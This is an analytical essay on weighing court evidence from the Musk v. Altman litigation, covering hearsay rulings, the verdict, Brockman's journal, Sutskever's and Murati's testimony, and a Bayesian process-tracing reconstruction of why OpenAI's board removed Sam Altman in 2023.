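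Trial testimony ranks only slightly above a deposition as evidence, and researchers often learn more from the deposition. In a deposition, a lawyer can question a witness for up to seven hours and ask how he knew each thing, as OpenAI's lawyer did with Sutskever's memo. At the trial, the judge limited each side's time, and the witnesses had already had months to learn what the others had said.

A company can also give a deposition through an employee it selects and prepares. This person reports what the company knows and may have no memory of the events. OpenAI's representative in the Musk case testified that the nonprofit had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit company, an admission that is damaging to OpenAI and probably accurate. Such testimony depends on the representative's preparation, though. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang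 just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that, in a copyright suit, a magistrate judge found that another OpenAI representative had not prepared properly and that his lawyers' objections had frustrated the questioning.

Judges' orders are easy to misquote. A March 2025 order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) contains the statement that Altman and Brockman "took advantage of Musk's altruism", but it appears under the words "Plaintiffs allege" because the judge was summarising the complaint. In her January 2026 order, she had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk because OpenAI and Microsoft had asked her to rule without a trial. Any inference in that order about somebody's intentions is therefore the most that a jury could reasonably conclude in his favour.

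The same order is excellent evidence on many basic facts. Judge Gonzalez Rogers described the facts in its background section as undisputed unless she noted otherwise. If two hostile, well-represented parties both accept that Musk gave about $38 million, or that he did not reply when Altman sent him a term sheet for the for-profit company on 31 August 2018, a researcher can accept it too.

### How far to borrow the rules of evidence

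In March 2026 the judge applied the hearsay rule, which generally excludes out-of-court statements, to several of the best-known sources on Altman's dismissal. Her rulings are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026):

| Source | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hagey's *Wall Street Journal* article | Out, including sentences that lawyers had quoted in McCauley's deposition | No trial witness wrote it |
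| Toner and McCauley's essay in *The Economist* | Musk's side could use the deposition questions about it | They were answering for their own words |
| A former OpenAI executive's posts on why he left | Out | Hearsay, and irrelevant to the purpose Musk gave |
| WilmerHale's findings and OpenAI's press release about them | Out, though witnesses could mention consulting lawyers | Testing them would have taken a "mini-trial" |
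| California and Delaware attorneys general's papers on OpenAI's restructuring | Out | Neither side had called anybody from those offices |

A year earlier, Musk's company xAI had offered press reports as proof that OpenAI had told investors not to back its rivals. The same judge ruled that newspaper articles are "classic hearsay", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

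Researchers should not copy these exclusions. Jurors hear the evidence once and can't check it, so a judge has to protect them from statements whose authors nobody can question. A researcher has months, which is enough time to compare an article with later exhibits and to hold the mini-trial. The letter from Delaware's attorney general is very good evidence that the state did not object to OpenAI's plans, even though the jury never saw it. But the reason for the rule still applies to research, because a claim deserves less weight when nobody has asked the person who made it how they knew it.

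The exception for business records is more useful. It admits documents that an organisation routinely makes, close to the time of the event, with information from someone who knew the facts. A log of safety tests would normally qualify. The exception does not apply if the document looks untrustworthy. The Supreme Court also limited it in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), where a railway wanted to use a statement it had routinely taken from its train driver after a fatal collision. The Court refused to admit the statement because such reports were useful mainly "in litigating, not in railroading". An AI lab's incident report may be just as routine, so a researcher should ask whether engineers needed it to fix something or lawyers needed it to defend the company.

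The rule on a party's own statements needs the most care. It let Musk use anything Brockman had written as evidence against Brockman, whether or not writing it hurt Brockman's interests and whether or not he knew the facts. The rule doesn't assume that such statements are reliable. It exists because a party can hardly complain that he couldn't cross-examine himself. Brockman could not use the same rule to bring in entries that helped him. The exception for statements against interest does depend on reliability, but it applies only if the speaker can't testify, and Brockman did.

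Courts also admit a person's statements about what they intended or felt when they spoke, but exclude statements of memory offered to prove the fact remembered. Historians draw a similar distinction between contemporaneous records and retrospective accounts, and researchers can adopt the courts' rule unchanged.

The pretrial order also dealt with how much attention Musk was paying, which researchers seldom ask about a witness. The judge let OpenAI ask about his trip to the Burning Man festival in 2017 because he had supposedly been negotiating with the other founders at the time. She barred questions about one possible cause of memory lapses because OpenAI had no other evidence for it. Researchers can apply the same standard by giving less weight to a witness who was demonstrably elsewhere and requiring evidence for any theory about why his memory might be bad.

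### What the verdict decided

The nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026. The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), shows that they answered only the questions about whether Musk had sued in time. The jury's role was advisory, AP reported, but the judge adopted its finding as her own and dismissed the claims.

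That verdict is consistent with at least two histories of OpenAI. In one, nobody promised Musk a permanent nonprofit. In the other, Altman and Brockman made that promise and broke it, and Musk found out, or should have found out, years before he sued. The jurors didn't have to decide which was true, so Musk was wrong to write afterwards that there was "no question" that the two men had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. The Decoder went too far in the other direction when it suggested that OpenAI's argument about Musk's own for-profit proposals had apparently persuaded the jury, because nothing on the verdict form concerned those proposals.

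The verdict does support one claim about the past, that Musk had reason to know about the for-profit plans well before August 2024, and the exhibits back it up. Altman sent him the term sheet in 2018 and a draft announcement of the new company on 6 March 2019. Five days later Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it, and in September 2020 he wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. But the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap on investors' profits, or told him that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved. So Musk could have known about the company's new form without knowing how much the nonprofit had given up.

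Musk announced on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder reported in its headline that he was already appealing, but an appeal begins when a notice is filed in court, which can be checked on the docket. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he would struggle, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts seldom disturb such findings. Even if Musk won, the case would probably return to the trial court, since appeals judges do not decide whose memory was right. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, said it was "not quite clear whether we ever will" see the substantive issues decided.

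A verdict for Musk would not have shown that his whole account was probably true either. To establish a charitable trust, he had to show that he intended to create one, that it held property and that it had a charitable purpose. Civil jurors decide whether each point is more likely than not. If the three were independent and each had a probability of 0.7, each would meet that standard, but the probability that all three were true would be only 0.34. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. A historian asserting the whole story needs the joint probability, which a verdict does not provide.

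### Brockman's journal

The most revealing exhibit in the case is a set of private notes that Brockman kept in 2017, which Musk's side calls a diary. That year the founders worried that building advanced AI would take more money than they could raise in donations. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. On 20 September Musk lost patience. He told the others by email either to go off on their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

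In the January order the judge set Brockman's notes beside what Musk heard at the time:

| Date | Brockman's private notes | What Musk heard |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | This is the "only chance we have to get out from Elon"; "what will take me to $1B?" | Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit structure |
| 6 November 2017 | "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose | The others wanted more results, and more fundraising, inside the nonprofit |
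| Later in November 2017 | Under the heading "our plan": "maybe we should flip to a for profit" | The judge quotes nothing |
| January 2018 | The judge quotes nothing | OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit |

The line from Brockman that drew most attention in January 2026 was "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". In the two sentences before it, he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit and did not want to say so. In context, he was explaining to himself why he should avoid making a promise, although the line resembles a confession when read alone. It is damaging in a different way, because it shows he knew that an assurance to Musk would be a lie if they changed course.

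Another passage is worse for Brockman. He predicted that if he and his colleagues went for-profit after a fight, Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Neither the fight nor the conversion had happened yet, but "correctly" was Brockman's own judgement of how they were treating Musk that November. He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Readers can take this as his reason for not doing it or as a verdict on what OpenAI later did. The note can't show which, because he wrote it before OpenAI acted.

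At the trial Brockman described the entries as frustration rather than a concrete plan. Frustration accounts well for the wish to be rid of Musk but poorly for the conclusion about the b-corp, which he recorded after a discussion with Sutskever. People also use journals to try out views they have heard from others, and the "we" in that entry may reflect Sutskever's opinion as much as Brockman's. That reading does not fit the question about a billion dollars, where Brockman wrote "me". Hindsight also makes that question look far more sinister, because his stake is now worth about $30 billion, which he could not have known in 2017.

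A private record like this is strong evidence of what its writer considered. Brockman had no reader to impress, and he could hardly have weighed a for-profit conversion on paper without considering one. The record is much weaker evidence of what the founders decided, because a decision needed other people, and his notes show only how he understood them. Under the heading "Our plan," he wrote only that they had been thinking that "maybe" they should convert.

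OpenAI's later actions are the best check on the November entry. It was still a nonprofit three months later, in February, when Musk left the board. A few weeks after that, in March 2018, Altman shared plans for a commercial venture with Microsoft. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors were "aware of these plans". Scott had no stake in the founders' quarrel, so his reaction is good evidence that an informed outsider saw the plan as a departure, though he was guessing about what the donors knew. OpenAI announced its for-profit company in March 2019, sixteen months after the entry, with the nonprofit still in control.

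Neither side's version fits this sequence well. If the founders had settled on a conversion in November 2017, they took a long time to carry it out and chose a different structure. But Brockman was doing more than venting, since he and his colleagues set up a for-profit arm soon after the obstacle he had named was gone. Most likely, Brockman and Sutskever wanted a for-profit company that autumn, had not decided to create one, and let Musk believe they were more committed to the nonprofit than they were. Whether that amounts to deceit depends largely on exactly what Musk was told.

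It is unclear whether those words are Brockman's own. According to the judge's order, Brockman gave the September assurance by email to Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser and board member who also worked for Musk. But according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), which carries a correction to its description of a 2017 email, Zilis told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". If Bloomberg is right, the assurance may be Zilis's paraphrase, and only the email itself would settle the question. An intermediary trying to keep the peace could easily turn "I'd be fine with that for now" into something firmer.

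The judge relied on the contrast between the assurances and the notes when she refused to dismiss the fraud claims in January. She decided only that a jury could find fraud on this evidence. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told Bloomberg that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances. That fairly summarizes what a jury might have concluded, but it sounds like a finding. Three months later Musk took only two claims to trial and fraud was not one of them, so neither the judge nor the jury ever decided whether Brockman had lied.

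Musk's testimony agrees with the exhibits on one important point. He said he had known about early talks on a for-profit company but that Altman reassured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman's reply of 21 September 2017 is such a reassurance, but it expresses enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure without promising to keep it. Musk's own email also gave the others the option of leaving to start something else.

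### What an oath does not reach

An oath makes lying riskier, mostly about things someone can check. It does little to improve a witness's memory, and it does not help with questions the witness does not answer. Sutskever's October 2025 deposition has examples of each.

When Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked what Adam D'Angelo had said to prompt the memo about Altman, Sutskever answered that he did not remember exactly. Molo asked for his "best recollection", and Sutskever then said that D'Angelo had asked him whether he had screenshots. John Dean had produced a quotation for Senator Baker under the same kind of pressure. Later Sarah Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked how Sutskever had obtained some texts between Altman and Brockman, and he didn't remember. When she asked whether they had come from Murati, he said, "Oh, I think they came from Mira Murati, yes." He may well have been right, since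 Murati gave him most of the others. But the lawyer supplied the name, and a researcher who quotes only the answer would miss that.

Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, let him say that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that it had grown since he left, but she instructed him not to say how large it was. Federal rules allow a lawyer to block an answer only in a few situations, mainly to protect privileged communications, and a stake in a company is not a communication with a lawyer. Molo argued that the size of the stake was relevant to bias. Sutskever agreed that he knew of no reason he couldn't disclose it, apart from his lawyer's instruction.

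On 17 October, magistrate judge Thomas Hixson ordered Sutskever to sit for a second deposition about his OpenAI stake, which Musk's lawyers argued might colour his testimony (Hemmadi, 2025). Sutskever objected that the order violated his constitutional right to financial privacy, according to CTech. He then limited what he would say, and Hixson declined for the time being to start contempt proceedings, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now* (Koenig, 2025). At trial on 11 May 2026, Sutskever confirmed to Musk's attorney that the stake was worth roughly $7 billion, according to *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). It had been worth about $5 billion the previous November.

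The size of a witness's financial interest matters more than the fact that he has one. Musk was asking for $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. If OpenAI had paid all of it and its value of $852 billion had fallen by the same sum, Sutskever would have lost about $1.2 billion. A researcher should therefore be somewhat more cautious about the parts of his testimony that helped OpenAI, such as his concession that he had relied on secondhand knowledge. That concession also embarrassed him, however, which is a reason to believe it. His statement that he had considered Altman a persistent liar did not help OpenAI, but his saying so in testimony added little weight to the claim because the lawyers already had his memo.

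Sutskever also testified that he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Agnolucci first told him not to answer, then withdrew her objection. He had received no bills, and when Molo asked why he thought so, he said he didn't know who else it would be. His sworn answer was therefore an inference he hadn't checked. Companies often pay for former executives' lawyers in cases about their old jobs, so the arrangement would be weak evidence of bias, though a witness might still feel some obligation.

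The public has only part of Sutskever's testimony. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that circulates online contains 27 pages from a transcript of more than 350, and some questions appear without answers. On page 168, Molo asks why the board decided to resign and reinstate Altman, one of the most important questions Sutskever was asked, but page 169 is blank in that copy. At another point, the court reporter stopped taking the record because the lawyers were talking over each other. Researchers should treat a claim like "Sutskever never mentioned it in his deposition" as unproven until they have read the whole transcript.

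The public record of trial testimony also has gaps. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) page offered live audio only from 4 May, about a week after the trial began. Musk testified in the first week, so early accounts of his testimony depend on what reporters in the courtroom wrote down. The court's official transcript should replace them wherever the exact words matter.

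### Murati before three audiences

Murati's complaints about Altman survive in versions she gave to Altman, to Sutskever for the directors, and to the court. A researcher can compare these versions to see how one witness's account changes with its audience.

The earliest version is her September 2022 list, which asked him to bring his concerns to her directly and reportedly did not accuse him of dishonesty. Few people would make that accusation to their own chief executive in writing, so its absence is only weak evidence that she trusted him then. The list also predates the dispute over the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, the clearest case of an alleged falsehood.

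In 2023 Mira Murati gave Sutskever screenshots of messages and of her own written review of Altman. The heading "lying" in Sutskever's memo was his word, though readers tend to assume that the person who supplied the evidence also made the accusation. The directors received the messages under Sutskever's headings, so they can't have known how Murati would have described them.

Under oath she went further than in 2022 and said that Altman had not told her the truth about the legal department's view of the safety review. Bloomberg Government also reported testimony, apparently hers, that Altman "undermined" her. By then she ran a competing company, and the lawyers had designed their questions to produce short, quotable answers.

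In all three versions, she complains that Altman went around her and told different people different things. She first made this complaint when he was her boss and could punish her for it, and she repeated it when she was his rival, so the rivalry did not create it. Her accusation that he was dishonest came later and is sharper. New events in 2023 could explain the change, as could a safer audience or a memory that had hardened after the firing. The 2023 messages support the first explanation, because they show her checking Altman's statement with Kwon at the time.

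She also seems to have been an unwilling witness. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that Musk's side told a magistrate judge that process servers and investigators had tried 11 times to hand her a subpoena, and that she and her security staff had "stonewalled" them. The judge allowed Musk's side to send it by courier. This account comes from the side trying to serve her, and wealthy executives avoid subpoenas for many reasons. Even so, someone eager to use the case against a competitor would have been easier to serve.

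### How litigation selects the record

Lawyers collect documents to win a case, so court records contain the most evidence on matters relevant to the legal claims. Musk's lawyers needed evidence about promises in 2017, so the public knows far more about what OpenAI's founders privately thought about corporate structure than about safety testing. Agnolucci repeatedly objected that questions about the board's process in 2023 were irrelevant. She may have been right legally, but AI governance researchers wanted answers to those questions.

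Lawyers can also miss documents. At the deposition Sutskever disclosed that he had written a second memo, critical of Brockman, and that his lawyers had a copy. When Molo complained that they had not produced it, Agnolucci replied that it was "never requested", although Musk's lawyers had known it existed. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reports that Hixson ordered Sutskever to hand it over, reasoning that all the public had known about the memo was that it was "self-deleting". The article describes it as a memo by Brockman, but Sutskever testified that he had written it, so a researcher who relied on the article would misattribute the memo.

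The way a genuine exhibit is presented can steer a witness. At the end of the deposition, Eddy noted that many of the exhibits Molo's team had handed to Sutskever were already highlighted, while the other lawyers received clean copies. Molo agreed that the highlighting was not in the originals. A witness who first notices a damaging highlighted line may answer differently than if they had read the whole message.

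Court records also make people who wrote things down look worse than those who did not. The file contains Brockman's doubts and his thoughts about money because he kept notes. Altman, Sutskever and Musk may have had equally awkward thoughts that autumn without recording them, so comparing the founders' motives on this evidence would be unfair to Brockman. His journal has also exposed him in a second case, because the plaintiffs in the copyright suit learned of it from Musk's case and won an order for it too.

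Executives at other labs have probably noticed that private diaries and memos can become court evidence, and they may write less down. Companies that expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant documents, but no law requires anyone to keep a diary or put an objection in writing. Sutskever was already using disappearing email for his memos in 2023.

This changes how much a researcher can learn from a file with no sign of dissent. Suppose an executive who doubted a decision would have written the doubt down half the time in 2017, but only one time in ten after seeing a colleague's journal in court. If the researcher starts with a 0.5 probability that she had doubts, finding no written doubt would lower it to 0.33 in the earlier period, but only to 0.47 in the later one. The real rates are unknown and will differ from person to person. If they have moved in this direction, the files that AI labs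 produce in future lawsuits will show less dissent than OpenAI's from 2017, and researchers will need former employees' recollections to find out who disagreed.

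## Reconstructing the dismissal of Sam Altman

Altman's dismissal is better documented than most decisions at AI labs. A researcher trying to work out why four directors voted to remove him on 17 November 2023 can draw on emails, a 52-page memo, a public announcement, a law firm's findings and sworn testimony. Process tracing is a method for combining such evidence. The researcher lists rival explanations of a single event, works out what evidence each would have left, and compares that with what was found.

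### Testing an explanation

Political scientists often sort such traces using four tests that Stephen Van Evera proposed in 1997. Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), classifies them by whether an explanation must pass the test to survive, and whether passing is enough to establish it. The examples here concern the claim that the directors fired Altman over a research breakthrough called Q*:

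| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | Some directors worried about advanced AI |
| Hoop | Still in contention | Eliminated | The directors knew about Q* before they decided |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | A director's message from that week gives Q* as the reason |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated | A full recording of the directors' talks shows them discussing little else |

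Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, because the same clue can count as a different test under different assumptions. He illustrates the categories with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse vanishes and the dog at the stable does nothing in the night. The dog's inaction suggests it knew the intruder, but Collier classifies this famous clue as only a straw in the wind.

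Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, drop the named tests because how strongly evidence supports an explanation is a matter of degree. They multiply the likelihood ratios between rival explanations and express them in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm, so a ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels. They suggest treating about 30 decibels as decisive, since in sound that is the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. One published example of a smoking gun has a probability of 0.2 if the explanation is true and 0.05 if it is false, which is only 6 decibels.

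Fairfield and Charman also insist on comparing an explanation with specific rival explanations, not just with its negation. If police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene, its weight as evidence depends on whether the other suspect is a stranger or a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. "The board did not fire Altman over candour" is too vague to test in the same way. Fairfield and Charman treat testimony as evidence that somebody said something, so their analysis considers the speaker's interests from the start.

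### Three explanations and who has held them

On the trust explanation, the directors removed Altman because they concluded that they could not rely on what he told them and that he played his executives off against each other. The directors gave a version of this in their announcement and have kept to it. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the cause was a lack of trust and not AI safety. At the 2026 trial, she said the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati testified that Altman kept "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

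Similar complaints predate that board. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine's account of Karen Hao's book, reports that some of Dario Amodei's team thought Microsoft's 2019 deal gave it more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them. Members of that team later founded Anthropic, so they have an interest in the story, but their complaint doesn't depend on Murati or the events of 2023.

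According to the safety explanation, the directors acted because they disagreed with Altman about how dangerous OpenAI's work was or how fast it should go. Altman has said they fired him out of fear of advanced AI. Reuters' unnamed sources gave a more specific version involving Q*.

The factional explanation is that some directors wanted control of the board or the company for themselves or their allies, or held a personal grudge. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Hagey's article opens with a dinner at which another investor, Peter Thiel, warned Altman that effective altruists would destroy the company. Mowshowitz accepts that Thiel said this but argues that effective altruism had nothing to do with the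 firing and that Altman's allies spread the story that it did. Khosla had money in OpenAI, and Mowshowitz, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, has his own reason to clear people who share that concern.

Other versions of the factional explanation don't involve effective altruism. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, pointed to a New York Times report that the directors had been fighting for over a year, partly about who should replace departing members. Some commentators suspected D'Angelo, whose company ran a chatbot service that competed with a product OpenAI had launched eleven days before the firing. Sutskever may also have had a personal grievance. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's article, Sutskever began looking to replace Altman after Altman promised both him and Jakub Pachocki that they could direct the company's research.

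At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's indirect connections to Anthropic. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei. Sutskever confirmed the marriage but had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link. The lawyer's questions show how OpenAI might have argued that these connections influenced a vote, but nobody testified that they had.

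The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, so a majority for removal needed all four of the others. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Sutskever and D'Angelo were not known as members of the movement, so effective altruism can't explain the decision without a further explanation of those two votes.

The three explanations overlap. The allegation that Altman misreported the safety panel's approvals for GPT-4 is a complaint about both candour and safety. His alleged promise to Sutskever and Pachocki is a complaint about candour that also gave Sutskever a personal grievance. Fairfield and Charman recommend turning overlapping explanations into exclusive ones by specifying which factor predominated. One way to do this here is to ask what the four directors would have done if the other factors had been absent:

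- Trust was the main reason if they would have removed Altman even had they agreed with him about safety and felt secure in their own positions.
- Safety was the main reason if they would have kept him, complaints and all, had they agreed with him about the risks and the pace of work.
- Faction was the main reason if they would have kept him had he posed no threat to their position or their allies'.

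Real directors may never have separated their reasons this neatly, and the four may have had different ones.

### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises on AI believable. *Decoding Intentions* criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT in a way that pushed rivals to cut corners, and praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude. The New York Times reported the next month that Altman had told colleagues by email that he had reprimanded Toner. He thought any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. Toner defended the paper as academic work. OpenAI's leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether she should leave the board.

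In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had forgotten what Helen Toner's paper criticised but remembered that it praised Anthropic. He called publishing it "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed removing her from the board with at least Altman, and had supported the idea "at least at one point". A few weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman.

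The quarrel fits none of the explanations well. It supports the factional explanation in Toner's case, because a director whose colleagues want her out has a motive to act first. But Sutskever was on the other side of the quarrel, and he had already been considering Altman's removal for most of a year. If fear of reckless development had united the four, Sutskever would probably not have criticized a paper that made the same complaint about OpenAI.

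The trust explanation fits the sequence best if, as Hagey's article alleges, Altman falsely told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave because of the paper. Discovering that Altman had misled him about a fellow director would help to explain why Sutskever sided with Toner so soon afterwards. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about his discussion with Altman, he said he didn't remember the specifics. A message between the two men from that month would be far better evidence than anything either of them could say now.

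### The Q* reports

Reuters reported on 22 November 2023 that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Its two unnamed sources linked the letter to Q*, a project that some staff thought might be a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The model could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources described it as one item on a longer list of grievances.

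One of the sources also said that OpenAI had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to staff. A company spokesperson replied that the message, from Murati, had told staff about media stories without commenting on their accuracy. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. This explanation passes its hoop test only if the directors knew about Q*, and the evidence on that comes from anonymous people who contradict each other.

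The story spread easily because Altman had said at a summit the day before his dismissal that he had recently been in the room for another advance at the frontier. Anyone who heard this after the firing would naturally connect the advance to it. The project was real. Reuters reported in 2024 that it had continued under the name Strawberry, and in September of that year OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

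The timing is a second difficulty. Toner has dated the directors' crucial conversations with Sutskever to October, and Sutskever's doubts about Altman went back at least a year. A discovery in the weeks before the firing could have hastened a decision the directors were already close to making, but could not have started the process. The weaker claim, that a discovery hastened the decision, may be true and is closer to what Reuters' sources said.

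### Weighing nine pieces of evidence

The table gives a rough judgement of how probable each piece of evidence is under each explanation, and readers can substitute their own. Each probability assumes that the researcher already knows the evidence in the rows above it, as Fairfield and Charman require.

| Evidence | Date and kind | Trust | Safety | Faction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman rebukes Toner over her paper, and he and Sutskever discuss removing her | October 2023; contemporaneous email, quoted in the press | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
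| Sutskever's memo accuses Altman of lying and setting executives against each other | Autumn 2023; contemporaneous, mostly from Murati | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The board announces that Altman was "not consistently candid" | 17 November 2023; contemporaneous | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The directors discuss a merger with Anthropic | 18–19 November 2023; contemporaneous press reports | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sutskever and Murati call for Altman's return | 20 November 2023; contemporaneous | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
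| Reuters reports a letter about Q* | 22 November 2023; retrospective, unnamed insiders | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| WilmerHale finds that the board gave its real reasons and that safety was not among them | March 2024; retrospective, commissioned | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sutskever testifies that he had considered removal for at least a year | October 2025; retrospective, executive | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Toner and McCauley describe a pattern of dishonesty | December 2023 to May 2026; retrospective, directors | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

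The memo is most useful for judging whether the board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him or because of concerns about safety. Sutskever cared a great deal about the dangers of AI and helped to lead OpenAI's work on them, so he would probably have opened with safety if it had been the main issue, but he opened by accusing Altman of lying. The memo is less useful for distinguishing a loss of trust from a factional struggle, because someone who wanted power would also fill a memo with complaints about conduct, which other directors would find more persuasive than ambition.

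The board's approach to Anthropic about a merger counts against the trust explanation. Directors whose only objection was to Altman's honesty had no obvious need to offer the company to a rival known for caution. But they needed a chief executive that weekend, and Amodei had run research at OpenAI. Sutskever, whose vote they had needed to dismiss Altman, opposed a merger and said the discussions lasted "extremely briefly".

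Sutskever's testimony also fits a factional dispute slightly better than a loss of trust, because he admitted that he had waited for a more favourable board. But someone who had distrusted his boss for a year would also have waited for the votes. Gizmodo wrote that Sutskever "pounced" once conditions seemed right, though he said the directors had asked him for the memo.

WilmerHale's findings are the strongest evidence against the factional explanation, because a finding that the old directors had a hidden agenda would have suited OpenAI. Toner and McCauley's later accounts are weaker evidence because, once they had accused Altman in public, they would have repeated the accusation almost regardless of their real reasons for removing him.

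The nine rows, multiplied together, favour trust over safety by a factor of about 23 (13.6 decibels) and trust over faction by a factor of about 3 (4.9 decibels). A researcher who starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third ends with 0.73 for trust, 0.24 for faction and 0.03 for safety. Fairfield and Charman would call 5 decibels clearly noticeable, but it is far below 30. A researcher who started by considering faction three times as likely as trust would end by considering them about equally likely.

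### Without the executives, and without Murati

The next step is to repeat the calculation without some of the evidence. Sutskever's testimony is the only executive's retrospective account with its own row. The calculation already leaves out Altman's explanations, Brad Lightcap's memo and Emmett Shear's post. A stricter version also leaves out WilmerHale's findings, because its lawyers interviewed executives months after the firing. Removing Murati's evidence means dropping the other memo and the row that includes her call for Altman's return.

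| Evidence used | Trust | Safety | Faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine rows | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Without Sutskever's testimony | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Without his testimony or WilmerHale's findings | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Without the two Murati rows | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Without any of these four rows | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Excluding Sutskever's testimony barely changes the conclusion about the board's main motive, though it removes the best reason for thinking that the process began long before Q*. If we exclude either the executives' accounts or Murati's, that motive is still the best-supported explanation, but its probability is only just over 0.5. If we exclude both, the remaining evidence can't distinguish between the three explanations. The faction explanation has a probability of at least 0.19 in every case, so calling it a myth is overconfident.

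The version that leaves out Murati's evidence is stricter than it needs to be. The memo is good evidence of what was on the directors' minds even if she was wrong about everything, because they read it and believed it, and their belief could have caused the firing. Discarding the announcement too, on the ground that Murati had influenced the directors, would mean discarding their stated reason because somebody had persuaded them of it.

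The directors' own messages from October and the first half of November would change these numbers most. If the directors discussed whom they could believe, the trust explanation would become much more likely. If they discussed how to keep Toner's seat, or whom they would rather see running OpenAI, the factional explanation would become the more likely of the two.

### Whether the board was right

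Even if the directors fired Altman because they distrusted him, they may have been wrong to distrust him, or wrong to fire him over it. Murati's reliability matters much more for judging their decision than for explaining it, because the judgment depends on whether the charges were true.

Mowshowitz argues that the board had a duty to fire Altman, or its members are lying about what happened, or both. But the directors may have honestly believed allegations that were partly mistaken, and Sutskever's deposition suggests this was possible with the GPT-4 Turbo episode. The allegations may also have been accurate without creating a duty to fire him, since a board can instead warn a chief executive, appoint new directors to watch him, or give him a chance to answer. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal.

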